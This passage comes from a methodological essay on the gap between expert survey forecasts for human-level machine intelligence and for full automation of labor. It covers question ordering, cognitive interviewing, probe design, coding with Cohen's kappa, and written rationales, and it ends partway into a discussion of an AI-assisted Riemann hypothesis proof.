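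The FAOL date and the date for the occupation respondents had just named moved by similar amounts, although both estimates are uncertain by decades. Respondents may have based their FAOL date on that occupation, which would be sensible because FAOL arrives only when the last occupation can be automated. But this would also mean that the HLMI dates are too early, because the people who gave them hadn't been prompted to consider the hardest task.

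### The order of the questions

If respondents had just estimated dates for several easy tasks, those questions could also have led them to give earlier HLMI dates. Someone who has been thinking about laundry and computer games may take these as typical of "every task".

Seeing a list of easy tasks beforehand can't explain the gap in 2022, which was the widest of the three rounds. On the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, the HLMI and FAOL questions are alternative versions of part 1 of 7, and the narrow tasks are in part 5, so people in the HLMI group gave their dates before they saw the tasks.

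The order in 2023 is less certain, because AI Impacts says it changed "the order and flow of the questions". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, human extinction first came up on the third page in 2023. In the 2022 questionnaire, it also first appears in part 3, after the timing questions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the timing questions still came first in 2023. For 2016, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes only part of the randomisation logic, so it doesn't establish what each respondent saw first.

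### Reluctance and unstable beliefs

Some researchers may have resisted the idea of **machines being in charge**. "All occupations" includes chief executives, generals and heads of government, and if machines did all these jobs, they would arguably have taken over. Researchers who hold the common view that AI is a tool people control might choose a very distant date to avoid that conclusion.

Some survey results fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked how likely some advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. In 2023, respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities question about automating AI researchers more often than any other. Discomfort could explain this, but the question may simply have been hard, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

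This explanation has problems. HLMI also includes every decision that a manager or a general makes, so the reluctance should affect both questions unless the word "occupation" makes the consequences much more vivid. These researchers were also willing to consider frightening outcomes. In 2023, 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. And FAOL doesn't require anyone to hand over power. Machines could be capable of governing a country even if its citizens refused to let them, so a person who dismisses FAOL for this reason has probably assumed that it requires adoption as well.

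Finally, researchers may have **no stable belief** about either milestone. Few had thought much about the subject, and whether they were asked to name dates or probabilities was enough to double the predicted wait for HLMI. In the FAQ, lead researcher Katja Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's main limitations. Grace and colleagues suspected that some researchers had misunderstood other questions too, because far more than expected answered 0% or 100% when estimating how much slower AI progress would have been with less money, computing power or data.

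However, unstable beliefs can't explain the direction of the gap. If people were only guessing at random, HLMI should sometimes have come out later than FAOL, but it was much earlier in every round. Something in the questionnaires must bias the guesses in one direction. Unstable beliefs would explain why a small influence has such a large effect, so this explanation only works together with one of the others.

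### What the public answers could show

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023, so anyone can test some of these explanations without a new survey. One proposal is to check whether people who happened to get harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. Each respondent got four of the 39 tasks. Six tasks had an even chance only after more than ten years:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
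- replicating a machine learning paper (12)
- wiring a house (17)
- researching and writing a machine learning paper (19)
- proving publishable theorems (22)
- solving a long-standing problem in mathematics (27)

If all combinations of tasks were equally likely, about half the respondents got at least one of these six. The analyst can compare this half's HLMI dates with the other half's, separately for each answer format. The analyst should sort respondents by the tasks they received, not by the dates they gave, because a pessimist will give late dates for everything.

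This test works only if respondents saw the tasks before the HLMI question, which they did not in 2022. For 2023, the analyst should first check the order in Grace and colleagues' published diagram of the survey flow. If the tasks came first and harder tasks led to later HLMI dates, that would show that examples influence what people imagine when they read "every task". If the harder tasks made no difference, the earlier questions might still matter for FAOL, since asking people to name one of the last occupations to be automated is a much stronger prompt than four random tasks.

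If the tasks came after the timing questions, the same data can be used for the reverse test, because the HLMI and FAOL groups both went on to estimate dates for tasks from the same list. According to AI Impacts, the random draws at different stages of the 2023 survey were uncorrelated, apart from the answer format, so the two groups should give similar dates for a task such as folding laundry unless the earlier questions influenced their answers. If the FAOL group, which had already considered occupations, gave later dates, the FAOL questions must have made them more cautious about AI in general. If not, the caution was limited to occupations.

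A third comparison uses only the FAOL group. Each person gave one date for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and another for FAOL. If the FAOL date is usually only slightly later, the late FAOL dates come from how people think about hard occupations. A small difference is expected because the occupation only had to be among the last. If the FAOL date is often decades later, the phrase "full automation of labor" must itself lead people to give later dates, perhaps because it makes them think of adoption.

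Grace and colleagues do not report any of these three comparisons.

### What each explanation predicts

The existing data can't show what people were thinking when they answered. For that, researchers need to interview respondents, read their comments or change the wording. The seven explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Interview | Written comment | Changed wording | Hard to separate from |
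|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption read into FAOL | People talk about employers, unions or laws | Mentions resistance to replacing workers | FAOL comes earlier if "feasibility, not adoption" is next to the question | Reluctance (comments) |
| Physical work only in occupations | People picture desk work for HLMI and manual work for FAOL | Mentions robots for FAOL but not HLMI | HLMI comes later if the definition mentions physical work | Earlier questions (interviews) |
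| "Task" read narrowly | People describe tasks as having clear instructions and a measurable result | Mentions judgment or responsibility for FAOL | HLMI comes later if whole jobs count as tasks | Earlier questions (wording) |
| Disruption clause | People asked about FAOL bring up war, collapse or a ban | Mentions the same events | FAOL comes earlier if the clause is added | Adoption (comments) |
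| Earlier questions | People base their FAOL date on the occupation they just named | Mentions that occupation | FAOL comes earlier without the occupation questions | Physical work (interviews), narrow tasks (wording) |
| Reluctance to imagine machines in charge | People object to the idea itself | Insists that humans must decide | FAOL comes earlier if it leaves out positions of power | Adoption (comments) |
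| No stable belief | People change their answer or can't explain it | Calls the answer a guess | Many small changes move the dates | Any reading (a single wording change) |

Comments are weakest as evidence when a short remark fits two explanations. "Society would never allow it" could mean that the respondent was thinking about adoption, or that they couldn't accept machines in charge. "Governments will ban it" could refer to disrupted research or to a refusal to use the finished machines. Someone reading a comment can't ask, as an interviewer could, whether the machines would be capable of the work anyway.

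It is hard to tell from an interview whether earlier questions on the form influenced a person's answer. If a person mentions surgeons when explaining their FAOL date, they may always have thought of occupations as physical, or they may mention surgeons only because the form had just asked about them.

A new wording can also affect answers in more than one way. Adding "a whole job, such as a surgeon's, counts as a task" to the HLMI definition would correct a narrow reading, but it would also give people a hard example to think about, and either could lead to a later date. Leaving presidents and generals out of FAOL would make the milestone easier to reach, so even people with no reluctance would have a reason to give an earlier date. Separating these effects takes an experiment that changes the definition and the examples independently.

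## Interviewing experts while they answer

In a cognitive interview, an expert fills in the real questionnaire while an interviewer listens and then asks how the expert understood it. With the full automation of labor (FAOL) question, an interviewer might hear an expert talk about trade unions before writing down a number. A few dozen interviews can show that some experts read the question this way and how that reading leads them to a date, but not how common it is among thousands of researchers.

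Researchers use most cognitive interviews to repair draft questions. Hibben and de Jong contrast this with a descriptive approach of finding out what a question captures as it stands. ESPAI needs the descriptive kind, because AI Impacts keeps the old wording so that the rounds stay comparable. Researchers can also run such interviews after a survey has closed. But an expert interviewed today has seen several more years of AI progress than the 2023 respondents had, and so may think of different things when reading "every task".

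### Choosing the questions and the people

Hibben and de Jong recommend sessions of about an hour and never more than 90 minutes, since the work tires both interviewer and respondent. They estimate that a questionnaire takes two to three times as long as usual in a cognitive interview. The full ESPAI would just about fit, but with little time for any one question. The HLMI and FAOL pages are enough to study the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. The FAOL page has to keep the questions about single occupations that come before the main question, since they may contribute to the gap.

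Each expert should see one of the two milestones, chosen at random, and discuss it before seeing the other. Someone who sees both together will notice how similar they are and may make the dates agree, which ESPAI respondents had no chance to do. The researcher could also drop the occupation questions from half of the FAOL interviews. In a similar 2014 study, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center randomly gave interviewees one of two orders of questions about disability. According to Hibben and de Jong, people clearly interpreted the questions differently depending on the order.

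The sample should be varied rather than representative. A robotics researcher will probably think of physical work unprompted, and a language-model researcher may not, so the study needs both. It also needs people with early and late forecasts, because an interpretation of the question found only among late forecasters is a likely cause of their late dates. Some weeks before the interview, a recruiter can ask people whether they expect faster or slower progress than most of their colleagues do. Asking for a forecast at that stage would give them practice at the question. Researchers seem willing to compare their views with their colleagues'. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

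### Thinking aloud

The standard theory of the think-aloud protocol comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, but only a few items at once, perhaps four. People can say these items out loud with little extra effort. An expert who mutters "nurses, that's hard, sixty years" is voicing thoughts they were having anyway.

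An expert who is asked why nursing is hard for AI has to look for reasons, and some may be new to them. Those new reasons can change the date the expert gives. Ericsson and Simon therefore expect that voicing thoughts slows people down slightly without changing the course of their thinking, but that asking for explanations can change it.

Later experiments support the first half of this. In two studies with 201 people in total, thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a test of verbal reasoning. Researchers can score that test against right answers, which they can't yet do with a forecast for FAOL. The nearest equivalent is to compare the dates people give in interviews with those from similar people who answered silently.

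Thinking aloud feels odd at first, so the session begins with practice. Hibben and de Jong describe a common exercise in which the person pictures their home and counts the windows while talking. If the person goes quiet, the interviewer asks what they are thinking. If they talk freely, the interviewer tells them this is what the study needs.

After that, the interviewer opens the survey and says little, asking the expert to keep talking if they fall silent. The interviewer doesn't ask for reasons or show special interest in any particular remark. If the expert asks whether robots count, a good reply is "Whatever it means to you". The question is useful evidence because it shows that the expert noticed an ambiguity.

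The main strength of thinking aloud is that it can reveal interpretations of the question that nobody predicted. It also shows the order of an expert's thoughts, so the researcher can tell whether the expert thought of nurses before or after choosing a number.

Thinking aloud misses thinking that has become automatic. Ericsson and Simon compare adding 3 and 4, where the answer simply appears, with multiplying 17 by 45, where the intermediate results pass through short-term memory and the person can report them. An expert who has given the same timeline many times produces it automatically too, with no intermediate steps to report. People also tend to stop talking when the work gets hard, so the recording may miss the most interesting thinking. And someone who takes "task" to mean a benchmark, without noticing that it could mean anything else, has no reason to mention it. Survey researchers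 call this a silent misinterpretation. If an expert mentions adoption, that is therefore good evidence that they thought about it, but not mentioning it is weak evidence that they didn't.

### Asking probes

Probes are follow-up questions about how the respondent understood or answered a survey question. They can reveal misinterpretations that the answer alone doesn't show. An interviewer may read probes from a script or make them up on the spot, and may ask them right after an answer or at the end of the interview.

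| Method | What it finds | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Unexpected readings and the order of thoughts | Silent misreadings and practised answers |
| Scripted probes | Misreadings the researcher already suspects | Surprises; may also create problems that weren't there |
| Spontaneous probes | The reason behind an odd remark | Differences between experts, who each get different probes |
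| Probes straight after an answer | Thoughts that are still fresh | May influence the answers that follow |
| Probes at the end | Answers undisturbed by earlier probing | Forgotten thoughts, which people may replace with guesses |

The best time to probe an expert's answer about full automation of labor (FAOL) is after they have entered all three numbers and before they turn the page. The interviewer should not probe the earlier questions about truck drivers and surgeons. Otherwise the expert will reach FAOL after ten minutes of discussing occupations, unlike the survey's respondents.

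The wording of a probe affects how strong the answer is as evidence of what the expert was thinking. The following example is adapted from one Ericsson and Simon give about problem solving. If the interviewer asks, "Did you include physical jobs?", the expert may say yes without having thought about them before the question. "Did you have any particular jobs in mind?" followed by "Yes, plumbers" is better evidence, although the question hints that a good respondent would have had some in mind. The best evidence is a remark the expert makes unprompted while still working on the number, such as that plumbing will take a very long time to automate.

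Researchers may want to ask two questions that respondents can't answer from memory. One is "What would you have said if the question had been about tasks?" Respondents never answered that question, so they can only speculate. The other is "Why do people give later dates for occupations than for tasks?" The people who answered the FAOL question never compared their date with an HLMI date, so they can't recall a reason for the difference. Interviews can show how people read each question, but the researcher has to work out how those readings produce the gap.

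Hibben and de Jong describe a three-step format for questionnaires that people fill in themselves, such as ESPAI. The respondent first thinks aloud while answering. The interviewer then asks focused questions to fill gaps in what they observed, and finally invites the respondent to share experiences and opinions. The steps are ordered from the most direct evidence to the most speculative.

### A script for the FAOL question

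This script follows that order, for an expert who gets FAOL first:

1. Say: "I'm interested in how people read these questions, so there are no right answers. Please say whatever goes through your mind."
2. Practise by counting windows.
3. Open the form at the occupation questions. After about ten seconds of silence, say "Please keep talking", and otherwise say nothing.
4. When the expert has entered all three FAOL numbers, write them down. Ask: "What was going through your mind as you answered that last question?"
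5. Ask the neutral probes below, leaving out any that the expert has already answered unprompted.
6. Ask: "Would you change any of your numbers or leave them as they are?" Keep both sets.
7. Show the HLMI page and repeat steps 3 to 6 with matching probes.
8. Read out both dates and ask how they fit together.

The answer to the last step is fresh reasoning, not a memory, so it belongs in a separate part of the analysis.

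| Topic | Neutral probe | Leading probe to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | "What did you count as an occupation?" | "Did you remember to include manual jobs?" |
| Feasibility | "What would have to be true for you to say this had been reached?" | "You weren't thinking about whether firms would really use the machines, were you?" |
| Standard | "What did 'better and more cheaply' mean to you here?" | "Did you mean better than the best human?" |
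| Source of the number | "How did you arrive at that number?" | "Was it based on the surgeon question?" |
| Assumptions | "What did you assume about the years in between?" | "Did you allow for a war or a ban on AI?" |
| Reluctance | "How do you think other researchers would react to this question?" | "Does the idea of machines in government bother you?" |
| Certainty | "How sure or unsure are you of that number?" | "So you're fairly confident?" |

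Even a question without an obvious slant can influence the answer. "Describe the day when full automation arrives" encourages experts to picture adoption, with empty offices and idle workers. Asking what would have to be true also lets them describe a laboratory demonstration.

The phrase "better and more cheaply" has its own probe because it joins two conditions, and an expert could easily consider "better" but forget about the cost. The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007) lists words connected by "and" or "or" as a source of logical problems.

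The reluctance probe deliberately asks about other people. In a study of a mental health questionnaire in Saudi Arabia, researchers randomly assigned direct, indirect and general probes to the questions. Hibben and de Jong report that the indirect probe identified a topic as sensitive more often than the other two. An AI researcher may similarly find it easier to say that colleagues would dislike the idea of a machine prime minister than to admit their own dislike.

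ESPAI's respondents come from many countries, and probes don't work equally well everywhere. In a study where people commented on the wording of a letter, direct requests for opinions worked well with Spanish and Russian respondents but less well with Chinese and Korean ones. Questions about a person's own answer seem to work more consistently across countries than questions about the quality of the wording, so most of the probes above are about the person's answer.

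### Coding an invented interview

Next, a coder turns the recording into data by giving each relevant remark in the transcript two labels. The first is the answering step the remark belongs to (comprehension, retrieval, judgment or response), and the second is which explanation of the gap, if any, it supports.

The remarks below are invented. The speaker is a computer vision researcher who has just named nursing as one of the last occupations to be automated and given a 50% chance of that happening within 60 years. All the numbers in the remarks are also for a 50% chance.

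| Invented remark | When | Answering step | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "All occupations. So every job there is." | Thinking aloud | Comprehension | None |
| 2. "I said sixty for nurses, so it has to be at least that." | Thinking aloud | Judgment | Earlier questions |
| 3. "And hospitals still use fax machines." | Thinking aloud | Retrieval | Adoption |
| 4. "Nobody's going to elect a machine prime minister." | Thinking aloud | Retrieval | Adoption or reluctance |
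| 5. "Oh, call it a hundred." | Thinking aloud | Response | No stable belief (weak) |
| 6. "The machines would be doing the jobs. Oh, it says feasibility. Seventy, then." | After the feasibility probe | Comprehension | Adoption |
| 7. "Anything people get paid for, I suppose. I hadn't thought about it." | After the occupation probe | Comprehension | None |
| 8. "Every task. Well, benchmarks don't last long these days. Twenty-five." | Thinking aloud about HLMI | Comprehension | "Task" read narrowly |

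The researcher's first two dates are 75 years apart. Noticing the word "feasibility" led them to move the FAOL date 30 years closer to the other, so adoption seems important for this person. The change is an unreliable measure of adoption's effect, because people who have just spotted a mistake may overcorrect or want to please the interviewer.

Remark 3 would be weak evidence alone, because the mention of fax machines could be a joke. Together with remark 6, it suggests that the researcher was thinking about adoption before the interviewer asked anything.

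Remark 4 fits two explanations, adoption and reluctance, and a spontaneous probe would help tell them apart. The interviewer could ask, "Leaving the voters aside, do you think a machine could do the job?" An answer of "Easily" would suggest adoption, but reluctance is more likely if the researcher objects to the question itself.

Remark 2 supports the idea that the earlier questions matter, but its reasoning is sound and also applies to HLMI. Machines can't do every task until they can do every task in nursing, so the researcher's HLMI date should also be at least 60. The bigger mistake in this interview is in the HLMI date. A code shows what influenced an answer, but not whether the influence made the answer worse.

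Remark 7 should get almost no weight, because the researcher had no definition of an occupation in mind and gave one only because the interviewer asked. The coder still records the remark, since it shows that this part of the question had little effect on the answer.

Two people should code every transcript separately, because much depends on judgment. Their agreement needs a correction for luck. Suppose they look at 50 remarks and decide whether each shows an adoption reading. They both say yes to 8 and no to 34, and they disagree on the other 8, with each of them saying yes to 4 of these. They agree on 84% of the remarks. But each says yes to only 12 of the 50, so two coders who assigned their labels at random at those rates would still agree about 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

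κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) ≈ 0.56.

That is much less impressive than 84%. The coders should discuss the remarks they disagreed on, define the codes more precisely, and then code a new set of remarks.

The researcher then revises the script and repeats the interviews. Hibben and de Jong suggest at least two rounds, with a week or more for each. In the first round, the researcher usually finds that some probes confuse people and that some surprising remarks deserve their own probe. The survey questions should stay the same in both rounds, or the researcher can't combine the results. In a later round, the researcher can try a new wording, such as putting "feasibility, not adoption" beside the FAOL question, and should check whether it has removed the old misreading and whether it has caused a new one.

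### How many interviews it takes

The general guidance is to conduct 5 to 15 interviews per round. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, tested whether so few are enough. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately added flaws to the wording of each. Ten interviewers, who didn't know what the flaws were, then conducted 90 interviews with members of the public around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and found 210 different problems.

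Blair and Conrad repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 90 interviews to estimate what a smaller study would have found. On average, five interviews revealed 47 of the 210 problems, ten revealed about a third, twenty revealed half, and fifty revealed 80%. Serious problems tended to show up sooner, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious ones had less than a 50% chance of appearing. The true shares are probably lower, because new problems kept turning up until the last interviews, so there may be more than 210.

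An AI timeline study has an easier job, since it concerns two questions instead of sixty and is looking for something large. Blair and Conrad give a formula that helps here. If a share p of people have a certain problem, and an interviewer notices it with probability d when it occurs, the chance of noticing it at least once in n interviews is

P = 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ.

The 2023 answers put a lower limit on p. Among people who named dates, 85% of those asked about HLMI gave 50 years or less for an even chance of it, and half of those asked about FAOL gave 70 years or more. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so, apart from sampling error, at least 35% would have given 50 years or less for HLMI but 70 or more for FAOL. If a single misreading explains all of these cases, at least 35% of researchers have it.

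Suppose one cause affects about 35% of researchers, and the interviewer notices it in half of the interviews with those researchers. Ten interviews then have an 85% chance of revealing it, and fifteen have a 94% chance, so the usual small study is enough to find one dominant cause. But if seven causes each affect 5% of researchers, and the interviewer still notices each one half the time, it takes 64 interviews to have an 80% chance of noticing any particular one.

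The formula assumes that the interviewees are a random sample and that the interviews don't influence one another. Deliberately varying the sample violates the first assumption, and the second fails if an interviewer who has just heard three people mention unions expects the next person to do the same. Blair and Conrad also warn that their results are about finding problems, and that learning why they occur may require a different number of interviews. But they cite evidence that more educated people give more useful verbal reports, which should make AI researchers good subjects.

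Small samples are much worse at showing how common a reading is. If 5 of 15 experts read FAOL as adoption, the true share could plausibly be between 12% and 62%, even if the 15 were a random sample.

Agreement between studies is also limited. Blair and Conrad review comparisons between separate samples, between coders working on the same interviews, and between teams testing the same questionnaire, and conclude that reliability is "not especially high". In their own study, three questionnaire experts rated how much damage each problem would do, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.23. Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement between studies, since two sets of five interviews will often catch different problems. Even so, if a research team finds the adoption reading in its interviews, a second team should try to replicate the finding.

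### Whether people know how they reached an answer

The method relies on people being able to report their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that they often can't. People were sometimes unaware that something had influenced their response, or even that it was there. When asked to explain their responses, they seemed to offer a plausible theory of why someone would respond that way. People who had never been in the situation could produce similar explanations.

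A serious problem for timeline interviews is that experts may not give the real reasons for their answers. An expert who says "I chose a hundred years because of regulation" may be giving the reason that sounds most sensible. They also may not know that a question about surgeons, or a request for probabilities instead of dates, influenced their answer.

Ericsson and Simon replied that the experiments in the review had mostly used the kinds of question that their model predicts will fail. The researchers asked long after the event, or asked for general accounts, or asked about situations that never occurred. For example, they asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average, which a person can answer by guessing, without remembering anything. When people report their thoughts at the time or immediately afterwards, the reports closely match their behaviour. In one card-sorting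 experiment, participants announced where they would put each card, and put it somewhere else in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Sorting cards is much simpler than forecasting the end of human labour, so that figure is weak evidence of how accurate an AI researcher would be. The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, so both sides can trust a remark such as "I'm thinking about nurses". But "Nurses are the reason I said a hundred" is a theory about a cause, which the researcher should test in an experiment before believing.

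In an older experiment, an experimenter gave participants a hint while they worked on a puzzle. Those who felt that the solution came to them in a single step did not remember the hint, while everyone who described several steps did. By analogy, an expert who works towards a date out loud may notice that the nursing question affected it, whereas one who thinks of a hundred years all at once may not.

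Nisbett and Wilson's point about outsiders also suggests an easy check, which is to show the FAOL question to AI researchers who haven't answered it and ask them why someone might answer "a hundred years." If their guesses match the interviewees' explanations, those explanations may just be common theories about AI. If interviewees regularly mention something the others never guess, such as an occupation the interviewees had just named, it is more likely to be a real memory.

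### Experts who define a term only when asked

Experts are particularly difficult to probe because they are so good at answering. An AI researcher who is asked what "occupation" means will probably give a sensible definition within seconds, but that definition may have played no part in their forecast.

Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he invented a description, which was easy to catch because it didn't fit the patterns. If an expert invents a definition, it will usually be coherent, so a coder could easily mistake it for the one the expert used when answering.

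The simplest way to limit the damage is to mark in the transcript whether each definition came before or after a probe, and to report the two groups separately. The interviewer can also ask, "Did you have that in mind when you answered, or are you working it out now?" Some experts won't know, but many will say they are working it out. A stronger check is to give only half of the experts the definition probes after their first milestone. If that half then gives different dates from the other half for the second milestone, the probes have changed how people think about the subject.

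Asking experts for examples can reveal more than asking for a definition. In four experiments on concept learning, 20% to 25% of the descriptions from people who had successfully learned a concept were defective, usually because they were too broad. An expert may likewise define an occupation as any paid work but consistently exclude priests from FAOL. The interviewer can show the expert cards naming a priest, a plumber, a prime minister and a professional chess player, and ask which ones they had counted. The cards can influence the expert's answers, so they should come after the open questions.

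Researchers are also used to reviewing other people's work, and many will start listing flaws in the questionnaire. Hibben and de Jong advise against treating interviewees as critics of the design. If an expert complains that "better" is undefined, the interviewer should ask how the expert dealt with that when choosing a number, since they may have ignored it.

People probably think harder in an interview than when they fill in a survey. Someone who spends ten minutes discussing FAOL with an interviewer may notice the instruction about feasibility, but could skip it when alone at a screen. Interviews are therefore likely to understate careless misreadings, so a misreading that does occur in one is stronger evidence that survey respondents make it too.

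### The interviews behind ESPAI

AI Impacts has used a version of this method on its own survey. It reports in its FAQ that test respondents took the survey while talking aloud about what they thought the questions meant and how they would answer them. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students.

Asking people to say what a question means is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, in Ericsson and Simon's terms. They must settle on a meaning, even if they would otherwise have gone straight to a number. This helps find ambiguous words in a draft, because people stop at each one, but it is less suitable for finding out what an ordinary respondent had in mind. AI Impacts is not alone in departing from the original think-aloud method. Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003), in *Inside the Black Box*, observe that survey researchers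 changed it in important ways when they borrowed it from psychology, which may affect the quality of the data. Conrad and Blair (2003), in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, add that researchers had done very little to compare the resulting techniques.

The adoption and physical-work explanations of the gap came from question testing, so they are more than guesses. But Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 interviews in one sentence of their methods section, without giving the number of people interviewed, the probes used or how often either reading came up. Their cautious wording would be justified whether one person or ten misread FAOL.

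The interviews were meant to improve new questions before the survey went out, and a note of each problem is enough for that. To explain the gap, a researcher would have to record how each person read the old HLMI and FAOL questions and the dates they gave. If AI Impacts still has recordings or notes from its test sessions, a second team could code them for adoption and physical work without interviewing anyone new.

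## Learning from written comments and rationales

Interviewing fifteen experts takes weeks, but a survey can ask hundreds of people to type a sentence or two about how they read a question. They can answer in a comment box, in reply to a written probe, or in a rationale, which is a forecaster's explanation of their estimate. Written remarks are usually weaker evidence than interviews, but past surveys have already collected many of them.

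### Comment boxes

In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts put two optional boxes under the HLMI question, one for "comments on your interpretation of this question" and the other for the considerations behind the answer. Having two boxes is useful because it separates comments about how a respondent read the question, such as "I assumed robots count", from comments about the future, such as "robotics is slow".

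The FAOL page had the same two boxes, but they applied to the whole page, including the questions about single occupations. If someone wrote "I ignored regulation", AI Impacts couldn't tell whether they had ignored it for FAOL or only for surgeons. The boxes also appeared again after later topics, and the survey was meant to take about 15 minutes, so many people probably left most of them blank.

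These comments could be the most direct evidence on the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because they come from the people whose answers produced it. It is unclear whether they are public. AI Impacts told respondents that it would release an anonymised dataset, but not whether this would include the comments. Free text can reveal who wrote it, which is a good reason to leave it out. AI Impacts could avoid the problem by sorting the comments into categories and publishing each person's dates with only the category of their comment.

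Comments from the Müller and Bostrom survey are publicly available in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Many respondents gave their opinion of AI, but several had trouble with the survey's definition, which requires a machine to match a typical human in most professions.

One anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify, or whether the machine had to learn its profession as people do. If specialised systems counted, they thought AI might already have reached the target, depending on how finely one divides up the professions ("scientist" can be one profession or hundreds). Mark Bishop took the definition to require most professions simultaneously. He couldn't seriously imagine a machine doing that, so he thought even someone who expected machines to excel in some narrow fields would have to answer "never". Two people who agree about what machines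 will be able to do could therefore answer "already" and "never" because they read the definition differently.

Other comments concern which kinds of work HLMI must do. Argyris Dentsoras supposed that it should cover physical activities as well as mental ones. Rolf Pfeifer wasn't sure what "most human professions" meant, since new professions keep appearing. Another respondent listed scrambling eggs, knitting and putting on a necklace, and doubted that machines would ever match all human capability. The definition required HLMI to carry out only most human professions, so this respondent seems to have had a much harder milestone in mind.

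The comments show that experts read the definition in different ways, but not how common each reading was. PT-AI prints the comments without the commenters' forecasts, so outsiders can't check whether people who read the definition as Bishop did gave later dates.

### Written probes

Most people who use a comment box have noticed a problem, but with a written probe researchers can put the same question to everyone who sees it, including people who thought the survey question was clear. Survey researchers call the use of these probes web probing. Guidelines from the research institute GESIS, cited in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), describe it as using the probing techniques of cognitive interviews in web surveys to check whether questions are valid.

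For FAOL, the probe should appear on a new page after the respondent has entered all three numbers, with no way to go back and change them. It should begin with an open question, such as "What did you take 'full automation of labor' to mean?" A closed question can follow: "Were you thinking of when machines could do all the work, when they would actually be doing it, or neither in particular?" Closed answers are easier to count, but the closed question has to come second because its options suggest readings the respondent may never have considered.

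Only a random third of respondents should get the probe. The researcher can then compare their later answers with everyone else's to see whether the probe changed how they approached the rest of the survey.

A third of the 774 people who answered the FAOL question in 2023 is 258. If half of them reply to the probe and 43 of those 129 describe adoption, the estimated share is one in three, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The margin from 15 interviews would be much larger.

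But the margin is valid only if the people who skipped the probe are like those who replied. If none of the other 129 had adoption in mind, the true share among the 258 is 17%. If all of them did, it is 67%. Those are extreme cases, but they show that a high response rate matters more than a large sample, so it is better to ask one short probe if asking five would make most people skip them.

### LEAP's rationales and the Millennium Prize question

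LEAP collects much longer explanations. In its first three rounds, participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Experts wrote just over a quarter of those words, averaging 92 per rationale, and the public wrote most of the rest.

Misreadings can still ruin a question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what share of teaching time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools, then dropped the question from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. In a question about sales of "AI-discovered" drugs, people with high forecasts mostly read the term broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to question whether narrow tools would count. One of them asked about older statistical methods such as random forests.

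In the most instructive example, FRI asked experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist in solving", a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

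Some of this disagreement may come from the words "substantially assist". People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of work by humans and AI together, while those with low forecasts tended to be stricter. FRI's full criteria support the stricter reading, since they require a majority of five expert mathematicians to agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

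The question is also ambiguous about what counts as "solving". The criteria require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, but they don't mention winning the prize. Many people with low forecasts nevertheless pointed to the prize rules. Under those rules, the institute considers a solution only after publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. These forecasters thought the rules made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became.

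The conclusion follows for 2027, because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. It is much less obvious for 2030, since the two-year rule allows publication as late as the end of 2028. The argument works for 2030 only if the institute takes much longer than it has to, as it did in the one completed case, the Poincaré conjecture, where more than seven years passed between publication and the prize.

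In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution under its three conditions, so he gave only 2% for 2027. But he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median expert. Anyone who saw only the 2% would take him for an AI sceptic. He warns that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

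### Which readings the Riemann proof satisfies

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program. Two organisations behind the program and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

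Whether this counts as a "yes" depends on the reading:

| Reading | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI meaningfully sped up the work that led to a correct proof | Satisfied |
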